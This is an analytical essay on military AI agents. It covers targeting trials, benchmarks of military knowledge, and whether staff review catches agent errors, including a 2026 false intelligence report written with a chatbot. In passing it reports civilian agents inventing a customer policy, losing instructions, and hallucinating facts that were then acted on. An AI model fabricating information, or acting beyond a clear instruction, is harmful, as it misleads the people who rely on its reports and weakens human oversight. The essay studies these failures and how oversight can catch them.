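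The Air Force expects people to do less of the work that leads to a decision. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a human "in the loop" helps to create the decision, whereas with a human "on the loop", the computer makes, sorts and ranks all the recommendations and the person makes the final choice. Commanders would then be choosing from a list without having followed how it was made. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The DASH trials were well suited to testing this, since they put crews under realistic pressure and had scientists measuring their workload. The Air Force has not published a count of how many bad plans the crews accepted, which would have been more useful than another figure for speed.

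### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three decisions in a larger trial called MASH, with Space Force personnel among the operators. Each run used three tools from different suppliers, connected by software from the Air Force Research Laboratory. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley (2026) quotes a captain who said his crew had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time. This is one crew's recollection after a week of practice, but the speedup is again closer to seven-fold than to 400-fold. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the analysis was still under way, and neither article gives an accuracy figure.

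Accuracy matters more once tools feed one another. If each step were right 97 per cent of the time and nobody corrected anything in between, three steps would all be right in 91 per cent of cases, and all 13 in 67 per cent:

*0.97³ ≈ 0.91 and 0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67*

Real steps would not be independent, and people would catch some errors along the way. Even so, a headquarters that automated the whole sequence could get far worse plans than it would expect from the DASH-3 result.

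Another DASH followed in July 2026. Its task was to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action quickly, according to the U.S. Air Force's release *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley said in the same release that the scenario included rules of engagement that changed during the fight. Software assessed each run as it happened, so the organisers have detailed measurements, but the release includes none. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to war, but they will also make it harder to agree on what counts as a valid plan.

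### Narrow tasks and prepared data

The trials are good evidence that military results can be better than the civilian record suggests, but they removed most of the conditions that set off the civilian failures. Cursor's support bot invented a policy when it presumably had no document that explained the logouts, whereas the DASH-3 briefing gave the tools the facts they needed. Supplying facts this way also partly makes up for a model's lack of military training data. Yue's agent lost an instruction because the inbox was too large for its context window, while the DASH-3 crews and tools had only 20 pages of material and one hour to work. No published account mentions anybody planting text to mislead the software. A headquarters that kept its tasks as narrow and its data as tidy could reasonably hope for similar results, even from a model that would fail at running a shop.

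Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle management programmes, gave another argument for narrow tasks at the conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said that in such uses people still have a fairly good idea of what the answer should look like and can check the machine's work. This is convincing for routine planning, but less so for DASH-3, where the problems were unfamiliar and fewer than half of the humans' plans were valid. The crews knew so little about the subject that they were poorly placed to review the tool's answers, and this lack of knowledge also partly explains the tool's large advantage.

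Preparing the data will also be harder in a war than it was in Las Vegas. Staff can standardise tables of missile ranges and fuel consumption months ahead, and need to do so only once for each weapon. But the positions of aircraft, the state of runways and the cloud over a target change by the hour, and headquarters receives them in messages that no supplier has cleaned up. A captain told DefenseScoop that the tools in DASH-2 sometimes failed to recognise a message.

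## Scarce military data and unfamiliar jargon

The DASH-2 tools sometimes failed to recognise a military message, perhaps because its format or vocabulary was unfamiliar. General language models are trained mostly on public text, which contains only part of what a military staff needs to know, and this is a reason to expect military agents to do worse than civilian ones. Documents can supply missing knowledge but may not improve judgement about unfamiliar situations, so how much worse the agents do depends on which of the two they lack.

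### What public text leaves out

For *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, Ruiz and Sell (2024) downloaded 4,329 public documents from the US Army's publishing website. About two-thirds were general orders, which record matters such as awards and the creation of units. Only 166 were technical manuals, which explain how to operate and repair equipment. The Army restricts many other manuals because they would help an enemy. Orders and reports from current operations are usually classified, so commercial models have been trained on very few of them.

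Acronyms are also difficult because many have several meanings. CP can stand for a command post, a checkpoint or a contact point, and the reader has to work out which from the rest of the order. Even Ruiz and Sell, who work for the Army, mistakenly expand ATP as "Army Technical Publications" in their table, when the Army's term is "techniques publications". Soldiers have also used ATP for an ammunition transfer point. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a NATO research team stressed the need for accurate knowledge of military language, especially in chatbots.

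### Fuel and ammunition read as spare parts

Ruiz and Sell recorded one such misreading. They asked two small models how to ensure that an "ABCT", an armoured brigade, received its "Class III and Class V" as its units moved away from the "BSA", the brigade's support area. In the US military, Class III is fuel and Class V is ammunition. Zephyr, a general model, explained them as consumables and repair parts. The other, which the Army had trained on its own documents, got both right.

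Suppose an agent with permission to book transport made Zephyr's mistake. An order tells it to send CL III and CL V from the BSA to the lead battalion, whose tanks have fuel for eight more hours. The agent books trucks to carry filters and cleaning cloths instead. The trucks arrive five hours later, and the battalion radios back that the supplies are wrong. Loading fuel and ammunition takes an hour and the drive another five, so the right supplies arrive at hour 11. By then the tanks have been out of fuel for three hours, short of ammunition and stopped where an enemy could find them.

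An automated check would find nothing wrong with the booking, because the parts, the trucks and the destination all exist. An ordering system that required the class number would have avoided the error, since the agent could have copied "III" without interpreting it. Another simple safeguard is to make the agent write out every abbreviation and show the result to whoever sent the order. An officer who meant ammunition would probably notice the words "repair parts".

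Zephyr was a small model from 2023, and today's large models can almost certainly interpret the classes of supply, which many public manuals explain. These models are more likely to misinterpret a label that one headquarters invented for one operation.

### TRACLM and MilBench

During an Army experiment in October 2022, analysts at the Army's Research and Analysis Center used a small open model to summarise documents on classified networks, and found that it did poorly with jargon and descriptions of equipment. They then built three generations of a model called TRACLM. They based the third on Mistral 7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 500,000 questions and answers that another model had written from the Army's public documents, mixed with 300,000 general ones. The training took 26 hours on four processors.

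The analysts built MilBench, a set of multiple-choice tests, to measure the results. One test has 577 questions from courses at West Point and from study guides for the Army's staff college. In a second, the model must judge whether one sentence follows another in a military text.

| Model | Army exam questions | Next-sentence test |
|---|---|---|
| TRACLM, first generation | 31% | 36% |
| TRACLM, second generation | 58% | 65% |
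| TRACLM, third generation | 70% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no Army training | 61% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, no Army training | 73% | 59% |

Training on Army text helped, since the third TRACLM beat a related general-purpose model from Mistral on both tests. But Llama 3, a newer general-purpose model of about the same size, did slightly better than TRACLM on the exam questions. TRACLM's large lead on the next-sentence test is weaker evidence, because that test may draw on the same kind of doctrine it was trained on. TRACLM could also process only about 3,000 words at once, and it hallucinated more as it approached that limit.

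Ruiz and Sell keep the MilBench questions private because a model trained on them could score well without being competent in the subject. This makes commercial models awkward to test, since the supplier might log the questions.

### EdgeRunner 20B and a later test

In October 2025, the company EdgeRunner AI made a bolder claim for training models on military data. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) is a study of the company's own product, a version of an open model from OpenAI that can run on a laptop without a network. The company trained it on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites, and reported "parity" with GPT-5, then one of the best models available.

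The comparison used four sets of questions: 180 on infantry and other combat arms, 446 on battlefield medicine, 142 on cyber operations and 5,000 on general military knowledge. The models answered each set at three settings for how long they reasoned, and another AI model graded the answers. EdgeRunner won three of the 12 resulting comparisons, tied seven and lost two.

A tie here means only that the difference could have been chance. On the cyber questions at the medium setting, EdgeRunner made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5, which still counted as a tie because the test was small. On battlefield medicine at the highest setting, it made about 69 per cent more errors, which was one of its losses. The company withheld the absolute scores, so 39 per cent more errors could mean seven wrong answers instead of five, or 70 instead of 50. The company also generated three of the four test sets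 with much the same process as the training data. Army officers checked those questions and the company removed close matches, but similar wording could still have favoured its model.

There is no published independent test of EdgeRunner 20B, but Park, In and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach in *SALUTE*. They too had an interest in the result, because the Korean defence company Hanwha Systems provided 96 per cent of the funding. On 973 multiple-choice questions about public US doctrine and defence news, their specialised 8-billion-parameter model scored 86 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, and 92 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-5 had also screened the questions for quality, which may have raised its score.

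A specialised model like this would help a forward unit with only a laptop a lot, but a headquarters with a good connection would probably do better with a large general one, at least on published doctrine. None of these tests covers classified procedures, where a large model's advantage could disappear.

### Rare programming languages and private code

The clearest civilian measurements of this problem come from programming, where code either passes its tests or fails. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) gave four models hard tasks in different programming languages. They passed 59 to 89 per cent in common languages, 27 to 84 per cent in less common ones, and 0 to 1 per cent in languages with no public code. *CangjieBench* (2026) attributes the drop in rarer languages largely to scarce training data. It also warns that tests in specialised languages may not show whether a model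 failed because of unfamiliar syntax or unfamiliar hardware. An agent repairing an old radar's software could face both.

Private code causes a smaller drop. In Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a test of realistic software changes, Claude Opus 4.1 completed 22.7 per cent of the public tasks in 2025 and 17.8 per cent of those from private company code, a drop of about a fifth. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that such gaps can arise because models have seen the public tasks or are familiar with the projects. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a vendor's summary from September 2026, reports that every model still does worse on the private code.

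Yet models have improved by much more than the gap between public and private code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best result on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If a current model also lost a fifth on private code, it would still complete about 63 per cent of tasks, far more than any model completed on public code in 2025. Agents may therefore be able to work on military software that no outsider has seen, even if it is harder for them than public software.

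Ada, a programming language the Pentagon commissioned in the 1970s that still runs in many aircraft and weapons, is less of a problem for AI models than its reputation suggests. Much professional Ada code is industrial and unpublished, according to a contributor to *Steelman*, a forum discussion of a small model trained to write Ada. Still, AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) says that generative AI writes the language "quite well". AdaCore sells Ada tools, so it has an interest in saying so, but it tried the models on drone software that it had been working on with the Air Force Research Laboratory.

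Ada also has unusually good tools for catching mistakes. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that write in SPARK, a strict subset of Ada. The GNATprove tool checks the code mathematically and returns any errors, and the agent tries again. GNATprove can prove that the code matches its specification, but not that the specification is right. If the specification gives a radar's range in miles but the radar uses kilometres, the code can pass every check and still be wrong. Much old Ada code also lacks specifications precise enough for a prover, so engineers would have to write them first.

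### Documents, further training and classified data

The simplest remedy is to put the relevant manual, order or glossary in the prompt, as the organisers of DASH-3 did with their 20-page briefing. Staff can replace a document when it changes, and a reviewer can see what the agent was given. However, the document has to be on the right network, and somebody has to know that the agent needs it, because an agent that confidently misreads "Class III" as consumables will not request a glossary.

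Further training on military text removes the need to supply every definition, and it helps small models most. Its main weakness is that it goes out of date. When doctrine changes, the model still has the old version in its parameters, and when a better general model appears, someone has to repeat the training. Hegseth's target of fielding new models within 30 days would leave little time to do so.

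Public documents also contain little about current operations, so the Pentagon has considered letting AI companies train models on classified data. According to OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, *MIT Technology Review* learned in March 2026 that officials were discussing secure sites for this training. Models could already answer questions about classified documents, but they were not trained on them. Under the proposed safeguards described in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and only company staff with a security clearance could see it. Officials also wanted to test the models first.

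This was a plan, and public accounts do not show that the training has begun. The "government-tuned" models that Vincent described in September 2026 were on GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work.

Training a model on classified material could teach it about equipment and enemy tactics that no public text covers. But a trained model holds everything it has learned in one set of parameters, and nobody can reliably make it withhold details of an operation from a user who lacks clearance, the way a document store can block access to a file. The Pentagon might need a separate model for each group of people cleared to know the same secrets, which would be expensive and would leave less training data for each.

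The Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic's models shows another advantage of keeping secrets in documents rather than training them into a model. Any secrets trained into those models would have had to be trained into their replacements too, but a folder of documents works with any model.

### Knowledge or judgement

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether documents are enough. It tests mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Scale AI, which supplies AI to the Pentagon, led the work. Experts invented ten crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good brief. Twenty models received all the documents for each crisis and wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, which another model graded.

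The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of the requirements. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate depended on how much the model had to work out for itself.

| What the brief had to include | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% |
| A conclusion combining several facts | 49% |
| A judgement that no document states | 33% |

About six in ten failures were omissions. In a scenario about an American operation to protect Cuban civilians, one table listed seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners". It also listed the regime's weaknesses and separately recommended publishing evidence of killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. The models also made false statements. Where a brief had to list known facts, they fell into 44 per cent of the traps the experts had set, such as treating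 an unconfirmed report as true.

The models had all the documents, so missing documents cannot explain these results. More reasoning did not consistently help. The word limit explains some omissions, since removing it raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.078 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. The models' remaining difficulty is mostly in deciding what matters and what follows from it.

It's less clear that the models are worse at this than people. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human briefs for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. Four trained planners who graded the same sample agreed only moderately, so some of the requirements are debatable. A human staff might also miss many of the 1,257 requirements.

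Other tests suggest that vocabulary is not the whole problem. *WARBENCH* (2026), which uses 136 tactical situations from wars since 1945, found that open models reasoned much worse when terrain was complex or the two sides were very unequal. Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, found "critical gaps" when they tested 21 commercial models on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, much of which is public.

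Civilian safety settings can also cause failures. In MA-Bench, Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine briefs mid-sentence. The same model might write a hospital's emergency plan without interruption. The supplier can adjust the filter for a military customer, which is easier than training a model to make better judgements.

The claim that military agents will do worse than civilian ones is therefore too broad. Companies have private manuals, code and acronyms too, and armed forces at least publish official dictionaries of their terms. An agent that drafts a leave policy from the current regulation should do about as well in an army as in an insurance firm. An agent will probably do worse if it runs on a laptop in the field without the manual for the vehicle it is asked about, or if it has to interpret a situation that an enemy has deliberately made unlike any on record.

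Some of the disadvantage may come from restrictions on government systems rather than from language. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not connect AI to an inbox. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but a better grasp of military vocabulary would not have given the AI access to the inbox.

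A direct test would separate the effect of jargon from the difficulty of the task. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) does something similar for code by setting problems in languages with at least 340 times fewer public projects than Python. A military tester could rewrite an MA-Bench crisis as a civilian flood, keeping the same facts and inferences but replacing the military terms with plain words:

*cost of unfamiliar military language = score on the flood version − score on the military version*

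If the scores differed widely, glossaries and further training would be worth the money. If they were close, the agent would need better judgement, and until it had that, an experienced planner would have to check its brief for omissions.

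## Whether doctrine, checklists and staff review catch agent errors

In a headquarters, several people usually see an agent's brief before anyone acts on it, including the experienced planner who checks it for omissions. Most of the civilian failures involved no such reviewers. Lemkin was alone with the Replit agent and Yue with OpenClaw, while Cursor's support bot emailed its invented policy straight to a customer. If armed forces check an agent's work several times, they should catch many errors of this kind before anyone acts on them, provided that people actually carry out the checks and no single fault can defeat them all. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a flight of nuclear warheads in 2007 and a false intelligence report in 2026 offer evidence on both conditions.

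### Orders, rehearsals and flight decks

US operation orders have five standard paragraphs, which cover the situation, the mission, how to carry it out, supply, and command. A subordinate who receives an order explains the task back to the commander, who can immediately correct a misunderstanding. Units then rehearse. Specialists also look for faults in their own fields, so a fuel officer may notice a shortage that a lawyer would miss.

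Much of this would work with agents. Before an agent books any transport, software can make it list the planned trucks, cargo and destination, which amounts to reading the order back. This would help less with the failure Yue described, because an agent can repeat an order correctly and still lose it hours later, when the software compacts its context.

The best evidence that armed forces can do dangerous work reliably comes from aircraft carriers. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts observed US carriers at sea in the 1980s. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they describe very young crews landing jets on a short, moving deck, often at night, with few accidents. Several people watch each landing, and even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations if they see a danger. Crew members at different stations talk constantly, often repeating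 what others already know, which gives someone a chance to notice a mistake. When the pace rises, whoever understands the problem best makes the decisions, rather than the highest-ranking person.

CSIS reasonably worries that junior officers will not question a machine's plan, but a story from the carrier *Carl Vinson* suggests that armed forces can train low-ranking people to speak up and reward them for it. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) retells how a seaman reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman received a formal commendation.

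### Better instructions for agents

Research on agents gives the optimists some support. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues examined more than 150 runs in which several agents worked together on tasks such as writing software. They attributed over 40 per cent of the failures to specification and system design, roughly a third to poor coordination between agents, and more than a fifth to inadequate checking. One group of agents wrote a chess program and checked that it compiled, but not that it followed the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues also compare these failures with the habits of high-reliability organisations. For example, an agent that never asks for clarification ignores whoever has the relevant knowledge.

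Military staffs routinely specify tasks and check work, and compulsory checks helped Project Vend's shop too. But the study's largest category includes not only badly written orders but also agents that repeat steps, lose the conversation history or disobey a clear instruction. A better order would not prevent most of those other failures. When Cemri and colleagues improved the prompts and then the structure of one system, its success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 25 to about 41 per cent, a large gain that still left most of the programs wrong. The models dated from 2024, so current ones would presumably do much better with the same instructions.

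*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) takes the military analogy further, proposing that the Pentagon place agents under commanders who give them a clear purpose, qualify them for each task and accept the risk for what they do. Nichols's best argument is that an agent's general ability is a poor guide to how well it will do a particular task. In one set of published tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had managed. Soldiers qualify separately on each weapon, and an agent could likewise qualify separately for fuel orders and ship manifests. Nichols bases his claim that agents can work to a commander's intent on running dozens of them at home as a hobby, which is weak evidence that they could do so in a headquarters.

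Carrier crews also get faster and more frequent feedback than most staffs. A bad landing is obvious within seconds, and a busy deck handles so many landings that crews get constant practice at spotting trouble. An intelligence analyst who misidentifies a cargo may never find out, so approving a thousand reports without hearing of an error doesn't show that a reviewer is good at catching them.

### Sagan's objection

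The political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and close calls with US nuclear weapons for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and came away much less confident. One of his cases is a B-52 bomber that crashed near Thule in Greenland in January 1968 with four hydrogen bombs on board. It had been circling to watch the base's early-warning radar, as a backup in case the radar went silent. The backup created a new way for the warning system to fail, because if the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders in the United States might well have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

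In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argues that an added check can share a fault with existing ones, encourage people to rely on each other, or lead an organisation to take more risk.

A shared fault produces a common-cause failure, as it did with Claudius and its manager. Suppose that three officers review an agent's work and each misses 10 per cent of its errors. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that gets past all three is

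*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%*

Now suppose that half of each officer's misses have the same cause, such as an AI summary that all three read instead of the original documents. In 5 per cent of cases the summary misleads everyone. In the other 95 per cent, each officer misses about 5.3 per cent of errors independently, which keeps the individual rate at 10 per cent. The total is

*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05, or about 5%*

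That is 50 times as many errors, even though the officers are no less careful. Adding a fourth reviewer makes almost no difference if the same summary misleads that person too.

| Reviewers, each missing 10% of errors | Errors that get past all of them |
|---|---|
| Three, independent | 0.1% |
| Three, half of misses shared | 5.0% |
| Four, half of misses shared | 5.0% |
| The same three, plus one who works independently from the originals | 0.5% |

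Relying on other reviewers can do as much damage. An officer who knows that two colleagues will also read a document may only skim it. If all three skim and each misses half of the errors, 12.5 per cent get through even when the misses are independent. One careful officer who misses 10 per cent would let fewer through.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites *+972 Magazine*'s finding that Israeli personnel early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, software that identified suspected Hamas members as targets, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli army has said that its analysts must verify each target independently. Lavender is not known to be a language-model agent, but the people reviewing its targets were in much the same position as those who review an agent's work.

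Sagan's point about risk is harder to test. If new checks halve the share of errors that get through, but a headquarters then feels confident enough to act on three times as many AI-written reports, it will act on 50 per cent more errors than before. Pentagon officials cite human review when they defend the rapid spread of agents, but nobody has shown that agents would have spread more slowly with fewer reviewers.

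### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies what its radar detects and can fire with little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery's radar.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the shooting down of a British Tornado on 22 March, which killed its crew of two. The air-defence system's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and recommended firing. The system's operators believed a missile was coming for them and fired in self-defence, which even a weapons hold would have allowed.

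Other safeguards should have stopped the shot. An identification system should have marked the Tornado as friendly, but either the aircraft's transponder or the battery's ability to receive the signal failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through another battery and saw less of the surrounding airspace than they should have. The RAF's board of inquiry also blamed the criteria for classifying missiles and the rules for firing at them. It found that the crew had about a minute to decide and their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats instead of false alarms.

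On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot after the system misidentified the plane as a ballistic missile. A 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, cited by Brookings, found that the operator accepted the system's recommendation to fire without checking it against the other information he had. Paul Scharre gives a different account in *Army of None* (2018), in which the battery received an order only to ready its launchers, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode, without anyone knowingly approving the shot.

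Why did trained crews trust the system so readily? They had deployed to face heavy missile attacks, which leave little time for doubt. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the first 30 days of the war brought nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, and every sortie had passed within range of a battery, there would have been about four false alarms beside the nine real attacks:

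*4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) ≈ 0.31*

Nearly a third of the alarms would then have been for friendly aircraft, even though the software correctly identified 99.99 per cent of friendly aircraft. An agent that searches shipping records for weapons parts would have the same problem, because nearly all cargo contains none.

The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's studies of the shootdowns, warned in 2017 that people are very poor at watching an automated system and stepping in when it errs. These views are compatible if operators make decisions themselves rather than monitor the system's decisions. The Army's later manual requires crews to engage aircraft in manual mode, in which a human decides whether and when to fire. Crews are still expected to use automatic mode in most cases against ballistic and anti-radiation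 missiles. The software had classified the Tornado as one of these missiles, so a crew following the new rule could still make the same mistake.

Keating recalls a more successful human check from 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that an apparent American missile launch was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. By Petrov's account, the warning showed only a handful of missiles, which made little sense as a first strike, and ground radar had not confirmed them. He had reasons from outside the computer to doubt its warning, whereas the Patriot crews had very few such reasons.

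### The nuclear warheads from Minot

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 for a flight to Barksdale in Louisiana. All 12 were supposed to carry training payloads, but six had nuclear warheads. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require and flew to Barksdale the next morning. Hours after it landed, a crew unloading the missiles noticed the warheads. Nobody responsible for the warheads had known where they were for about 36 hours.

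Air Force procedures called for payload checks by the crew that took the missiles out of storage, the people who towed them and the people who loaded them. Staff could also have compared the missiles' numbers with a database. They skipped or rushed these checks. The bomber's radar navigator made only a spot check, on the wing that carried the harmless missiles. Somebody had changed the plan for which missiles to move, and the change had not reached the crew that collected them.

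Four checkers who each independently missed 10 per cent of errors would have let the warheads through one time in 10,000. But these checkers shared a habit of not looking, so their failures were not independent. Air Force investigators found that the bases had become lax about weapons-handling rules, and a Defense Science Board task force led by the retired general Larry Welch found that attention to the nuclear mission had declined since the Cold War.

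The Minot incident involved no AI, which makes it useful evidence about the safeguards themselves. Handling nuclear weapons is among the most strictly regulated military work, yet checks still lapsed, probably because the people doing them so rarely found anything. A reviewer of a good agent would rarely find anything either. If one report in 500 contains a serious error and an officer reviews ten a day, the officer will see a bad one about every 50 working days. Staying alert for that long is hard, and it gets harder as the agent improves.

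Military checks may still have value despite the failure at Minot. The Barksdale crew found the warheads during ordinary work, and the Air Force then removed several commanders and retrained its crews.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. This was false, according to four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the episode public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

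*US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) gives the fullest retelling of the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

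The military began planning to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board, and aircraft took off. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as reporting that officials looked more closely at the report "only just before the planned operation". They found that the analyst had used AI to help produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The military called off the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with the discovery. This seems to be a misreading, because in CNN's account the analyst wrote the report and the officials caught the error.

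All of the story's main claims rest on anonymous sources, and some have more support than others.

| Claim | Support in CNN's account |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
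| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not establish it |

The sources may not be independent either, because several people in one headquarters could have heard the story from the same colleague. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the command in Hawaii declined to comment, whereas Mehta reports that they did not respond. A defence official later told the Daily Beast that the department does not discuss specific intelligence reports (Ornedo, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026). Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

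Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general to investigate. In their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they call the episode a "potential" hallucination and cite public reporting. The letter therefore adds no confirmation, even though the senators sit on committees that oversee intelligence and defence. They also asked whether other serious failures involving AI and targeting had gone undisclosed.

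"Almost started a war" is one person's judgement. A boarding could have gone peacefully, and China might only have protested. The claim that American forces prepared to board a foreign ship because of a false report is better supported, and it is serious even if war was not close.

### Whether the safeguards worked

Nobody boarded the ship, which gives some reason for optimism. Officials examined the evidence before a dangerous act, found the mistake and stopped an operation that was already under way. Armed forces are right to be proud of that ability, and few civilian organisations could have done as well. PocketOS, for example, had only nine seconds and no reviewer to catch its agent's error.

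The main reason for doubt is that the error was caught so late. By then it had passed the analyst, whoever approved the report for release (if anyone did), the readers who raised the alarm and the staff who planned the interception. If three earlier checks had each independently missed 10 per cent of errors, only one false report in 1,000 would have reached the final check. With the shared cause from Sagan's objection, one in 20 would have. One late catch is therefore some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the earlier checks were weak or shared a fault. The military may have produced hundreds of false AI-assisted reports that spring and stopped nearly all of them early, but nobody has published a count.

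The checks probably failed for the same reason. Military readers take the standard format of an intelligence report as a sign that an analyst has weighed the sources in the usual way, but here AI had supplied both the conclusion and the format. Everyone who read the report was checking a plausible document instead of the ship's manifest. Many may have been unable to check further, since access to signals intelligence is usually tightly restricted. Officials seem to have learned that AI was involved only when they looked beyond the document.

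The most important missing fact is what prompted them to check the original intelligence. If a rule requires that check before a boarding, the safeguard worked, though later than anyone would like, but if one officer happened to have a doubt, the military was lucky. Keating observes that the public account does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light.

Whether a reviewer could have caught the mistake also depends on what kind it was. If the chatbot invented an item, anyone who opened the manifest could have seen that the item was not there. If it read the manifest correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, the reviewer needed an engineer's knowledge, because many industrial goods, such as pumps and valves, have both ordinary and nuclear uses.

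A careless analyst might have made the same error without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of the sources. The failure to check was an old human one, but AI made it quicker to turn an unchecked guess into a document that looked finished.

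The episode is a reasonably close match to the civilian failures. The cause was again a confident false statement from a language model, and the trigger was a user who passed it on, as in the court filings that cited invented cases. Only a late safeguard prevented the main harm. It is unclear whether the chatbot searched for the intelligence itself, as an agent would, or only read what the analyst gave it. It is also unclear whether the tool was a commercial product or a government one, though a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of the commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

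On the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and no check caught the error in time. Keating reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. He thinks the likely reason was outdated data in Maven, Palantir's command software. That would be a fault in the records, not an agent's hallucination, and the Pentagon has not published its own findings. Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This review helps if it brings in newer information, but rechecking the same outdated record would repeat the error.

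### Making checks independent

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* says nuclear powers broadly agree that a human should decide whether to launch, but warns that AI in the many systems that inform that human could create false confidence in what they report. A human decision is a weak check if software has filtered everything the person sees. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, and Ornedo reports that there is no single standard for verifying the output. Different tools could at least make different mistakes, but that benefit would be small if most of them are copies of the same few commercial models, and the military would still have the confusion of inconsistent standards.

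Some remedies take little effort. Staff could mark where AI contributed to a report and link each important claim to the original document. One reviewer could work from those originals without seeing the AI's conclusion first. In the example of the three officers, adding that reviewer cuts the errors that get through from 5 to 0.5 per cent, whereas adding another reader of the summary doesn't reduce them at all. The reviewer needs time and the right clearance, so a headquarters could reserve this check for reports that might lead to force, such as one used to justify sending an armed party onto a Chinese ship.

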